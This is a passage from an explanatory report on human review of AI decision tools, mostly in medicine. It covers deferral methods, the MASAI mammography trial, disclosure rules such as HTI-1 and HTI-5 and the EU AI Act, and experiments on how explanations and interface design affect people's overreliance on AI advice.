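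The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so errors can be more frequent among the scans that the tool decides or among those that show a bleed. Suppose the tool gives both answers for 400 of 1,000 scans and sends them to a radiologist. Those sets always contain the right answer, so all 100 errors that the guarantee allows could fall on the 600 scans that the tool decides, an error rate of about 17%. And if only 6% of scans show a bleed, a tool could miss every bleed and still be right 94% of the time. The provider can fix this second problem by running the procedure separately on scans with and without a bleed, so that the 90% applies to each group.

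### Confidence figures from language models

A product team that builds on a general-purpose model often can't see the model's internal probabilities, so the easy substitute is to ask the model to write a confidence figure next to its answer. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested whether such figures can help decide when to defer a case. They gave eight open-weight models 3,888 single images from brain MRI scans and asked whether each image showed a tumour or gross abnormality. Some images came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the others from healthy volunteers.

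The researchers then used the correct answers to test every possible threshold. On the patients' images, no threshold kept any model's error rate at or below 5% on the images it answered. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the images, and no other model could answer more than 2.5%.

The confidence figures barely separated right answers from wrong ones. MedGemma-4B, which Google fine-tuned for medicine, gave an average confidence of 95% while missing more than half of the images with a lesion. Gemma-4-12B's confidence mostly reflected which answer it gave, averaging 97% for "tumour" and 90.5% for "no tumour" whether the answers were right or wrong. For two models, at an error limit of 20%, accepting every "tumour" answer regardless of confidence covered more images than any confidence threshold could.

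A test on healthy brains could also mislead a buyer because, as Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out, it would make the models that miss the most tumours look safest. InternVL2.5-8B answered "tumour" on only 4.3% of the healthy volunteers' images, so it met the 5% limit without deferring any of them. But it missed 58% of the patients' images that showed a lesion.

The models were fairly small, and each received only one image, whereas a radiologist would see a whole scan. The reference labels came from several types of MRI image combined, so some "missed" lesions may not have been visible in the image the model received. The results are good evidence against trusting an untested confidence figure, but they don't show what the largest commercial models can do.

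*DoC* (2026) provides some evidence on larger models in conversations. It trained a model to follow emergency medical dialogues and choose, as each one unfolded, whether to give a diagnosis or wait. In 60 test dialogues, after 30% of the dialogue, the model was right on 70.0% and the one clinician tested was right on 61.7%. With the complete dialogue, the clinician was right on 90.0% and the model on 80.0%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol also did better than the clinician early on. Still, a quarter of the trained model's first diagnoses were wrong, and a comparison with only one clinician is weak evidence.

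Waiting for more information is different from handing over the case, so *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave clinical language models three choices on synthetic cases: decide, ask for missing information or defer to a clinician. This revealed differences between models that were hidden when they could only answer or abstain. For the Qwen model, the method was a trade-off between autonomy and safety, not an overall improvement. The paper does not count any deferral as correct, because no clinically validated labels exist for when deferral is appropriate. Without such labels, a test can measure how often a model defers, but not whether it defers on the right cases.

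All these tests are medical, and a legal or customer-service assistant would need its own tests. The consequences of a mistake are different in those fields, and often nobody is on duty to take the case. New York's chatbot answered one question only when the auditors repeated it, so its refusals cannot have depended only on how hard the question was.

### Modelling the reviewer's errors as well

Learning to defer takes into account the reviewer's chance of error as well as the tool's, whereas a confidence threshold is based only on the tool's. Developers train a second model on past cases for which they have the tool's output, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. For each new case, this model estimates whether the tool or the reviewer is more likely to be right, and routes the case based on that estimate and the cost of a review. In effect, it applies the rule above with separate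 estimates of *p* and *h* for each case.

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is an early example in medicine. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described it, and *Nature Medicine* published the paper in 2023. CoDoC needs only the confidence score of an existing diagnostic tool, so a hospital can add it to a product it isn't allowed to alter. From past cases, it estimates how often the tool and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for people with and without the disease. It smooths these estimates, because a dataset with few cancers would otherwise produce erratic thresholds, and then defers to clinicians at the scores where they do better.

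The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In British practice, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third gives an opinion if needed. Compared with this process, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives, detected as many cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial tools. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no deferral strategy based on the score could have significantly improved results. A buyer therefore cannot assume that adding deferral will improve a particular product.

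All of these results came from applying CoDoC to past readings. The British readers had examined every mammogram, in the ordinary mix of cases. With CoDoC in use, they would see only the cases it passed on, and they might perform differently. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop the system, called the medical settings hypothetical.

Later work has been less consistent. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. Radiologists alone were right on 91.9% of findings, the AI alone on 92.0%, and radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. Standard learning to defer reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, passing the case to a radiologist together with the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to radiologists.

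A version that received only the name of the finding, such as a fracture, did as well as any other. It couldn't tell apart X-rays with the same finding, so its gain came from matching readers to findings, not from detecting difficult patients. If that holds up, a product team could get much of the benefit from a short table showing which reader is better at each finding. But the dataset is small, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' answers, which hides differences between individuals. Standard learning to defer beat the AI and the radiologists on two larger datasets, but there the researchers had simulated the AI's errors at a set rate for each finding, which is an easy pattern for a second model to learn.

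*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system in which a language model defers uncertain cases to a reviewer and writes out the main reasons for and against the diagnosis.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on using AI scores to allocate human review comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms need only one reader.

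*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* describes a trial in which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the commercial product Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas. If the software failed to process an examination, it went to standard double reading. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the software never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

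*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancer detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

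| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers. Only 7.2% of examinations in this group scored 10 and went to two readers.

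Interval cancers would increase if the software sent cancers to a single reader who then missed them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just below the 20% limit, so the trial met its target, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

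Radiologists in MASAI's AI group had both the allocation of readers and the marks, so the trial can't separate their effects. The radiologists' judgement also mattered a great deal, because they were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, and they recalled only 38.9% of them. The trial used one product, one make of mammography machine and one reading unit, where only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

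A woman with a score below 10 may still have cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* tested two versions of the software on past examinations. The older version, which was close to the one in MASAI, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, more than half of these interval cancers would have gone to a single reader.

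Results from routine screening are consistent with the trial's. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, which found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. PRAIM did not randomise the women, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

Dutch researchers have tested a bolder arrangement, in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and two radiologists read the rest. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading Supports Safe Workload Reduction* reports that they ran it on 41,469 examinations from Utrecht, taken between 2003 and 2018. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9% of examinations, and that detection and recall stayed close to those of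 double reading. This study also replayed old cases, so its evidence is weaker than MASAI's, even though the change it tests is more far-reaching.

### Harder work for reviewers, and unequal deferral

If a tool decides the easy cases, reviewers are left with the hard ones. These probably take longer, so the Dutch system's 38% cut in examinations may not save 38% of radiologists' time. RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* reports that the lead researcher, Sarah Verboom, wants further research on reading time, ideally a prospective trial. A radiologist who sees only difficult scans may also tire sooner or lose her sense of what a normal one looks like. Her error rate would then be higher than the *h* the team measured before it introduced deferral.

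A team can respond by sending reviewers a random sample of the cases that the tool would have decided. If the tool answers 600 cases, checking 5% of them adds 30 reviews. Reviewers then still see some ordinary cases, and they can find errors among confident answers that nobody would otherwise look for. The hard cases remain just as hard, so the team still has to allow more time for each. In MASAI, a reader still examined every mammogram, which avoided much of the problem but made the saving smaller.

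Deferral may also affect groups unequally. A tool trained on few patients from one group may give them low confidence scores, so more of them wait for a person. It may also give them scores that are too high, so it defers too few of them and they suffer more errors. Overall coverage and error rates can hide both problems, so a team should calculate both rates for each group.

If the tool really is less accurate for a group, the cost rule recommends sending more of that group's cases to people, so equal deferral rates are not the right goal in themselves. The extra deferrals do harm mainly when the review is slow or poor. Calibrating the tool separately for each group is a better remedy than equalizing the rates, but it takes a lot of data. For conformal prediction to guarantee 99% coverage on scans with a bleed, the provider needs at least 99 such scans from each group. At a base rate of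 6%, that means collecting about 1,650 scans per group.

The team also needs to know which group each person belongs to. Hernström and colleagues note that up to 35% of the women in MASAI's target population had an immigrant background, but the trial did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can use its data to check whether single reading worked equally well for them.

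## What should buyers, users and affected people be told about the tool?

A hospital can set a sensible threshold for deferral only if the provider tells it how often the tool is wrong and for which patients. Users and affected people need different information. Disclosure to any of these groups prevents harm only if it reaches someone who can still make a choice and changes what they choose.

### Model cards

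A model card is a short, structured document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A good card lists both the intended uses and the uses the model is not meant for. It also breaks test results down by group, so readers can see whether a model with a high average score does poorly for older women, for example. A card for a finished product has to describe the filters and rules around the model as well.

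The card below describes Scaida BrainCT-ICH, the bleeding detector, and draws on the FDA's public summary. The row on emergency scans applies the test results to a department where 6% of scans show a bleed.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Alerts radiologists to head CT scans that may show bleeding, so that they can read those first |
| Users | Trained radiologists |
| Patients and scans | Patients aged 22 or over; scans without contrast dye |
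| Output | Bleeding suspected or not; no location or type of bleed |
| Not for | Diagnosing or ruling out a bleed, or removing scans from the queue |
| Test set | 294 scans, 63.9% with a bleed |
| Test results | Sensitivity 86.7%, specificity 88.7% |
| Expected per 1,000 emergency scans | 52 bleeds flagged, 8 missed, 106 false alarms |
| For the hospital to add | Its own base rate, results on its own scanners, and who can switch the tool off |

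The size of the test set matters as well as its share of bleeds. It contained about 188 scans with a bleed, so the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is roughly 81% to 91%.

The radiologist could use a much shorter version at the worklist, perhaps covering only the output, the exclusions and the expected false alarms. For the patient, two sentences might be enough: "Software checks head scans so that radiologists can read urgent ones sooner. A radiologist reads your scan whether or not the software flags it."

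A card can also expose a fault that accuracy figures miss. In a letter to federal health officials, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a tool that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. The tool treated high healthcare costs as a sign of medical need. Black patients often have less access to care, so their care costs less at the same level of illness, and the tool underestimated how ill they were. It could have predicted costs very well and still underestimated their illness. A card stating that the tool used costs to measure need would have given buyers grounds to object, but only if they knew that costs don't reliably reflect need for some patients.

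### What regulators ask providers to disclose

In 2024 the device regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom issued non-binding joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under the principles, providers should work out who needs which information and deliver it where and when that person will use it. If a detector is unreliable for patients who have had brain surgery, the radiologist should see this in the worklist rather than have to find it in a manual.

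The EU AI Act requires much of the same content for high-risk systems, which are subject to design, documentation and oversight duties because they are used in a listed area. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people. The instructions also cover human oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs and how to collect its logs.

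A provider could list sensitivity and specificity and consider the accuracy item complete. When asking what share of flags will be correct at its own base rate, a hospital would do better to cite a different item, which covers the information deployers need to interpret the output. The instructions go to the hospital, so they don't directly help the patient.

The FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears, so a hospital can read one before talking to a salesperson. A summary's usefulness depends on what the provider reported. For instance, if one gave the tool's sensitivity but not the number of scans used to measure it, the buyer couldn't judge how far to trust the figure.

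### Source attributes in American health records

The United States went beyond advice for the predictive tools inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies the software that holds these records. Hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects what they are paid, according to The National Law Review. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system in 2024. A condition of certification therefore affects almost every American hospital.

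In late 2023 the agency finalised a rule known as HTI-1, which The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. From January 2025, companies that supplied predictive tools with their record software had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each tool. A typical example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises what the attributes covered:

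- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and population, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from, how its makers validated it and how well it performs
- how its makers would maintain and monitor it

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses and any use of demographic data or data on patients' social circumstances. The companies had to write all this in plain language but could put it behind a link, so a doctor looking at an alert might have to click to find it. HTI-1 also required the companies to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

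The duty did not cover every tool in a hospital. It usually would not have applied to a bleeding detector that the hospital bought separately, from an imaging company, even if the detector's alerts reached the same radiologists.

The rule had at least two audiences. The criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) required the software to let a limited set of identified users choose which tools to activate. These users had the most use for the 31 attributes because they could reject a tool for the whole hospital. ONC also hoped to reach ordinary clinicians, and its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised them to say to their managers and software companies, "show me the source attributes!"

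Hospitals could use an existing layout for the information. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* updated a one-page label, first made for a model called Sepsis Watch, to fit the new attributes. Anyone may copy and adapt the updated label, including for commercial products.

### Why the agency withdrew the requirement

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the disclosures began, the agency proposed to abolish them, partly for political reasons. President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI and racial equity that HTI-1 cited, and a new order required agencies to remove rules that hindered American leadership in AI. ASTP/ONC (2025), as the agency was then called, also argued that the disclosures had not worked.

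The agency's main argument was that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also knew of no hospital that had dropped a deficient algorithm, or tested one on its own patients, because of the rule. Makers of record software had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to engage with the information. The agency concluded that it had been wrong to assume that hospitals and clinicians would find the attributes valuable when choosing tools.

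That conclusion may be correct, but the evidence for it is thin. The agency's source for what clinicians do was a letter from the association of software companies, which bore the cost of the rule. The proposal cites no counts of how often users opened the attributes, although software can easily record clicks on a link. It also relies on the absence of *public* evidence, but a hospital committee that decides against a sepsis alert has little reason to publish its decision. The claim about busy clinicians is plausible, but it is weak evidence about the few people in each hospital who choose which tools to activate.

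The agency also withdrew its earlier forecast of savings. In HTI-1 it had estimated that disclosure could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would compare models and adopt more sensitive ones. It later found no research showing that the attributes improved how hospitals evaluated AI. Less than a year is a short time to test a ten-year forecast, but the forecast was optimistic. It assumed that a hospital that learned of a better sepsis model could switch to it, which may be difficult if the hospital's current alert comes with its record system.

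The complaint about unequal treatment was harder to answer, because record-software companies had to disclose and manage risks while other technology firms selling similar health tools did not. ASTP/ONC accepted that it lacked the legal power to treat them all alike. The disparity could equally justify extending disclosure to the other firms, but the agency could not do that by itself. It also reported that the companies found the requirements burdensome and thought they held back innovation.

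### The objections and the final rule

The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. The Medical Group Management Association warned that medical practices would have to assess companies' AI tools on their own and take on inappropriate risk. The Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange doubted the agency's assumption that products would stay the same without the certification requirements. It thought companies might drop existing functions as the products developed.

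California's attorney general began an inquiry in 2022 into how healthcare organisations use commercial decision tools. According to the state's letter, many of the hospitals he questioned relied on the seller's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about the underlying models, and reported that sellers withheld important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data without checking whether this reduced bias.

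The California Department of Justice also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. The respondents were members of a body that promotes responsible AI, and people can call information important without reading it, so the survey doesn't rebut the agency's claim that nobody opened the attributes. The inquiry is better evidence because it describes a gap in what hospitals knew. But it began before the disclosures existed, so it can't show whether they filled that gap. California argued that if the cards were hard to use, the agency should improve them instead of abandoning them.

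ONC finalised the new rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026 and published it on 28 October, with effect from 28 December. The rule removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 ONC had proposed to remove. In its letter, the hospital association had defended the privacy and security criteria and the AI disclosures. ONC kept the privacy and security criteria but removed the AI disclosures and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

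The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports the objection that hospitals and clinicians would now have to vet AI tools without standard disclosures. ONC replied that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, possibly the next one, HTI-6. Commenters also feared that companies would charge extra for functions dropped from certification. According to The Legal 500, ONC answered that customers were probably paying for these functions already and might now see what each one cost. In its impact analysis, ONC assumed that companies would put their savings into innovation and not directly into lower prices.

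Hospitals can still ask for the information. The National Law Review advises developers of predictive tools to check their obligations under customer contracts, device regulation and anti-discrimination law. A large hospital group could require the 31 attributes in its next contract and attach the DIHI label as the form to fill in. A small practice has less bargaining power, so the medical practices' objection is the most persuasive of those the trade bodies raised.

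Any future disclosure scheme could avoid arguments over whether anyone read the information by tracking its use. The company would count how often users opened the card, and the hospital would record whether the card led it to reject, restrict or locally test a tool. Neither would cost much compared with writing the cards.

### Software that a clinician can check

American device law gives some providers another reason to explain their tools. Since 2016, it has excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from FDA review. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

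A doctor using a tool that recommends antibiotics can follow its reasoning and reach her own view if it shows the patient's test results, the treatment guideline it applied and the patient's allergy record. She can't do that if it shows only "drug B, 87%". FDA guidance on whether doctors can independently review a tool's recommendations therefore calls for a plain-language account of the tool's logic, the data behind it and its validation results. The doctor also needs enough time to use this information, which is a problem in an emergency.

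The bleeding detector can't qualify for the exemption, however well its provider explains it, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. The exemption also depends on whether the professional *can* review the basis for a recommendation, which is easier to establish than whether she does. HTI-1 had the same problem, because access to the source attributes was easy to require but nobody measured their use. The next section covers the separate design problem of what the tool should show beside each result.

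### Telling people that AI is involved

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A city's permit assistant would need such a notice. The duty does not help a patient whose scan the detector has flagged, because she never interacts with the software. For some high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, other articles require the deployer to tell people that a system helps make decisions about them, and those articles also give people a right to an explanation of the system's role.

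A notice alone gives people little to act on. Visitors who accepted the limitations of New York's MyCity chatbot were not told which of its answers were wrong. The notice might have prompted some of them to check, but they would have had to find the rule elsewhere, which the chatbot was supposed to save them from doing.

A notice is more useful when it names a next step. A rejected applicant can act on "Software helped to rank your application; write to this address within 14 days to have a person review it", but not on a general statement that the company uses AI.

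### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long entitled applicants whom a lender turns down to a statement of the specific reasons. Its implementing regulation requires the lender to give the main reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty applies to the lender's decision, whether a loan officer, a simple scorecard or a complex model produced the score, so a lender that uses a model it can't explain still has to find the true reasons.

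These reasons can change what an applicant does. If the letter gives "debts too high in relation to income" but she repaid her largest loan last year, her file probably contains an error, which she can dispute. If the reason is correct, she knows what to work on, but not how much lower her debts must be relative to her income.

A counterfactual explanation fills that gap by describing a change that would have led to a different decision. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 540 on this invented scale:

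score = 400 + 4 × income (in thousands of dollars) − 3 × debt payments (as % of income) + 10 × years in current job

An applicant earns $50,000 a year, spends 40% of it ($20,000) on debt payments, and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 400 + 200 − 120 + 20 = 500, so she is 40 points short. She could gain those points by cutting her debt payments to about $13,300 a year, or 26.7% of her income, or by staying in the job for four more years.

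Income is less simple because earning more also reduces the share of her income that goes to debt payments. A program that changes one input at a time would calculate that she needs to earn $10,000 more, since each extra $1,000 adds 4 points. If her debt payments stay at $20,000, the two effects together mean she needs only about $6,500 more, so the program's explanation gives her the wrong target even though it is true to the formula.

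The lender also has to choose which counterfactual to send, since several are correct. It should leave out changes the applicant can't make, such as being older, and probably offer more than one of the rest. It can't safely promise approval, because it may have replaced the model by the time she reapplies. US law requires the lender to give reasons for a denial, but not counterfactuals.

### Public registers and hiring audits

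Some disclosures are for people who have no case of their own, such as journalists, researchers and elected representatives. The British government publishes records of algorithmic tools used in the public sector, in a standard format with a short plain description and more technical detail. The Dutch government runs an online register that covers ministries, municipalities and other public bodies. A reader can learn, for example, that a city uses software to select people for benefit checks, and then ask how the city tested it.

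An agency writes its own register entries, and it must first recognise that its software is an algorithmic tool. A missing entry may therefore mean that the agency has no such tool or that it never reported one. For the same reason, the number of entries is a poor measure of success. A better measure would be the number of tools that agencies changed or withdrew after outsiders read the entries.

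New York City's Local Law 144 requires private employers to disclose when they use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, and must publish a summary of the audit. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

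The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, the rates are 40% and 25%, and the impact ratio for women is 25/40, or 0.63. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picked the best candidates of either sex.

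Employers largely decide whether the law applies to them. It covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and an employer may conclude that its recruiters still make the real decisions. A candidate who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company has broken the law, uses no such tool or has judged its tool to be exempt. If she finds an audit and dislikes the ratio it reports, she can withdraw, but the law does not oblige the employer to assess her another way.

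## What should the user see when the tool gives its result?

A radiologist who receives an alert has to judge it from what is on her screen, even if the hospital has a complete model card on file. The screen's designer decides whether the tool's answer appears before or after she forms her own, how to express the tool's confidence, what explanation to add, whether to link to sources, and how much work it takes to accept or reject the answer.

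Experiments on these choices are most useful when they report separately how often people follow the tool when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong (overreliance). A screen that makes people agree with everything increases both rates. If the tool is usually right, average accuracy can then improve even though people catch fewer of its errors.

### Explanations and team accuracy

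*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested whether explanations help when people and an AI are about equally good at a task. Many earlier studies used an AI far better than its users, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their accuracy.

Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. Other groups judged book reviews or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. One condition showed the AI's answer and its confidence. Others added an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

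On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. Highlighting produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes on their own.

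The researchers also tried showing the reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but anyone who doubted its answer still had to find the right one, and accuracy did not rise significantly.

### Steps that force users to think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts users before they quickly accept a tool's answer, such as asking for their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online participants. Each participant saw photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the high-carbohydrate ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

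Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
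| Chose correctly across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that when the AI was right, people were slightly less accurate with a forcing step than without one (roughly 67% versus 72%).

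The three steps did not differ significantly, but the benefit varied more across people. Among those who said they enjoy demanding thinking, forcing raised the share who got both choices right on the AI's errors from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes because mazes let them vary how hard the task was and how hard the explanation was to check. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only the named exit. The others also saw a highlighted path to it, and this path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

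The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50. The estimated difference was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76), measured on the statistical model's own scale, not in percentage points. Accuracy in the large mazes also rose, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

Another 170 people received the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". They overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path, in both the medium and the large mazes, and no less than people who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw a version in which the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and their overreliance fell to almost nothing.

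### Newer experiments with written explanations

Language models can now write fluent reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations increased the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 37.7% of people with an explanation overrode it, compared with 40.0% without one, but the difference was not significant. The researchers caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

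Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then an explanation. The prediction made them more accurate. The explanation did not further improve their accuracy, which ended at 48.8%, but it raised their average confidence rating from 3.61 to 3.81.

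The format of an explanation also matters, and its effect depends on the user's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared text with bar charts. With text, people who had no experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than text did, at 59.0%. A product team that tests its explanations only on its own engineers could easily choose the wrong format for the public.

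Results with professionals are mixed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that people read the explanations in a tool for planning nurses' shifts, but spent less time looking at the shift plan itself. They said they liked the explanations, but neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly. This is a reason to keep explanations short, since reading them may leave less time for examining the evidence.

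*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin conditions, in which such explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that several common interventions had a neutral or negative effect on whether people relied on AI appropriately.

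### The tool's answer first, or the user's?

Asking for the user's answer first should prevent anchoring, the pull of a number or diagnosis that someone has already seen. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group consulted the AI from the start of each written case. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then gave the AI the case and their answers. The AI listed where it agreed and disagreed.

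Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted it. The 3.0-percentage-point difference between the groups was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On final diagnoses and next steps alone, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%.

This finding may not apply to weaker tools. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), so relying on it early was usually a good strategy. The second opinion may also have been less independent than it looked. The system prompt instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but judging by the transcripts, the answer appears to have influenced its analysis anyway. A product team can avoid this by sending the model the case without the user's answer, then comparing the two answers.

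In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. The AI group answered first and then saw suggestions from GPT-5. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 25.4% of cases before the suggestions and 57.5% afterwards, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

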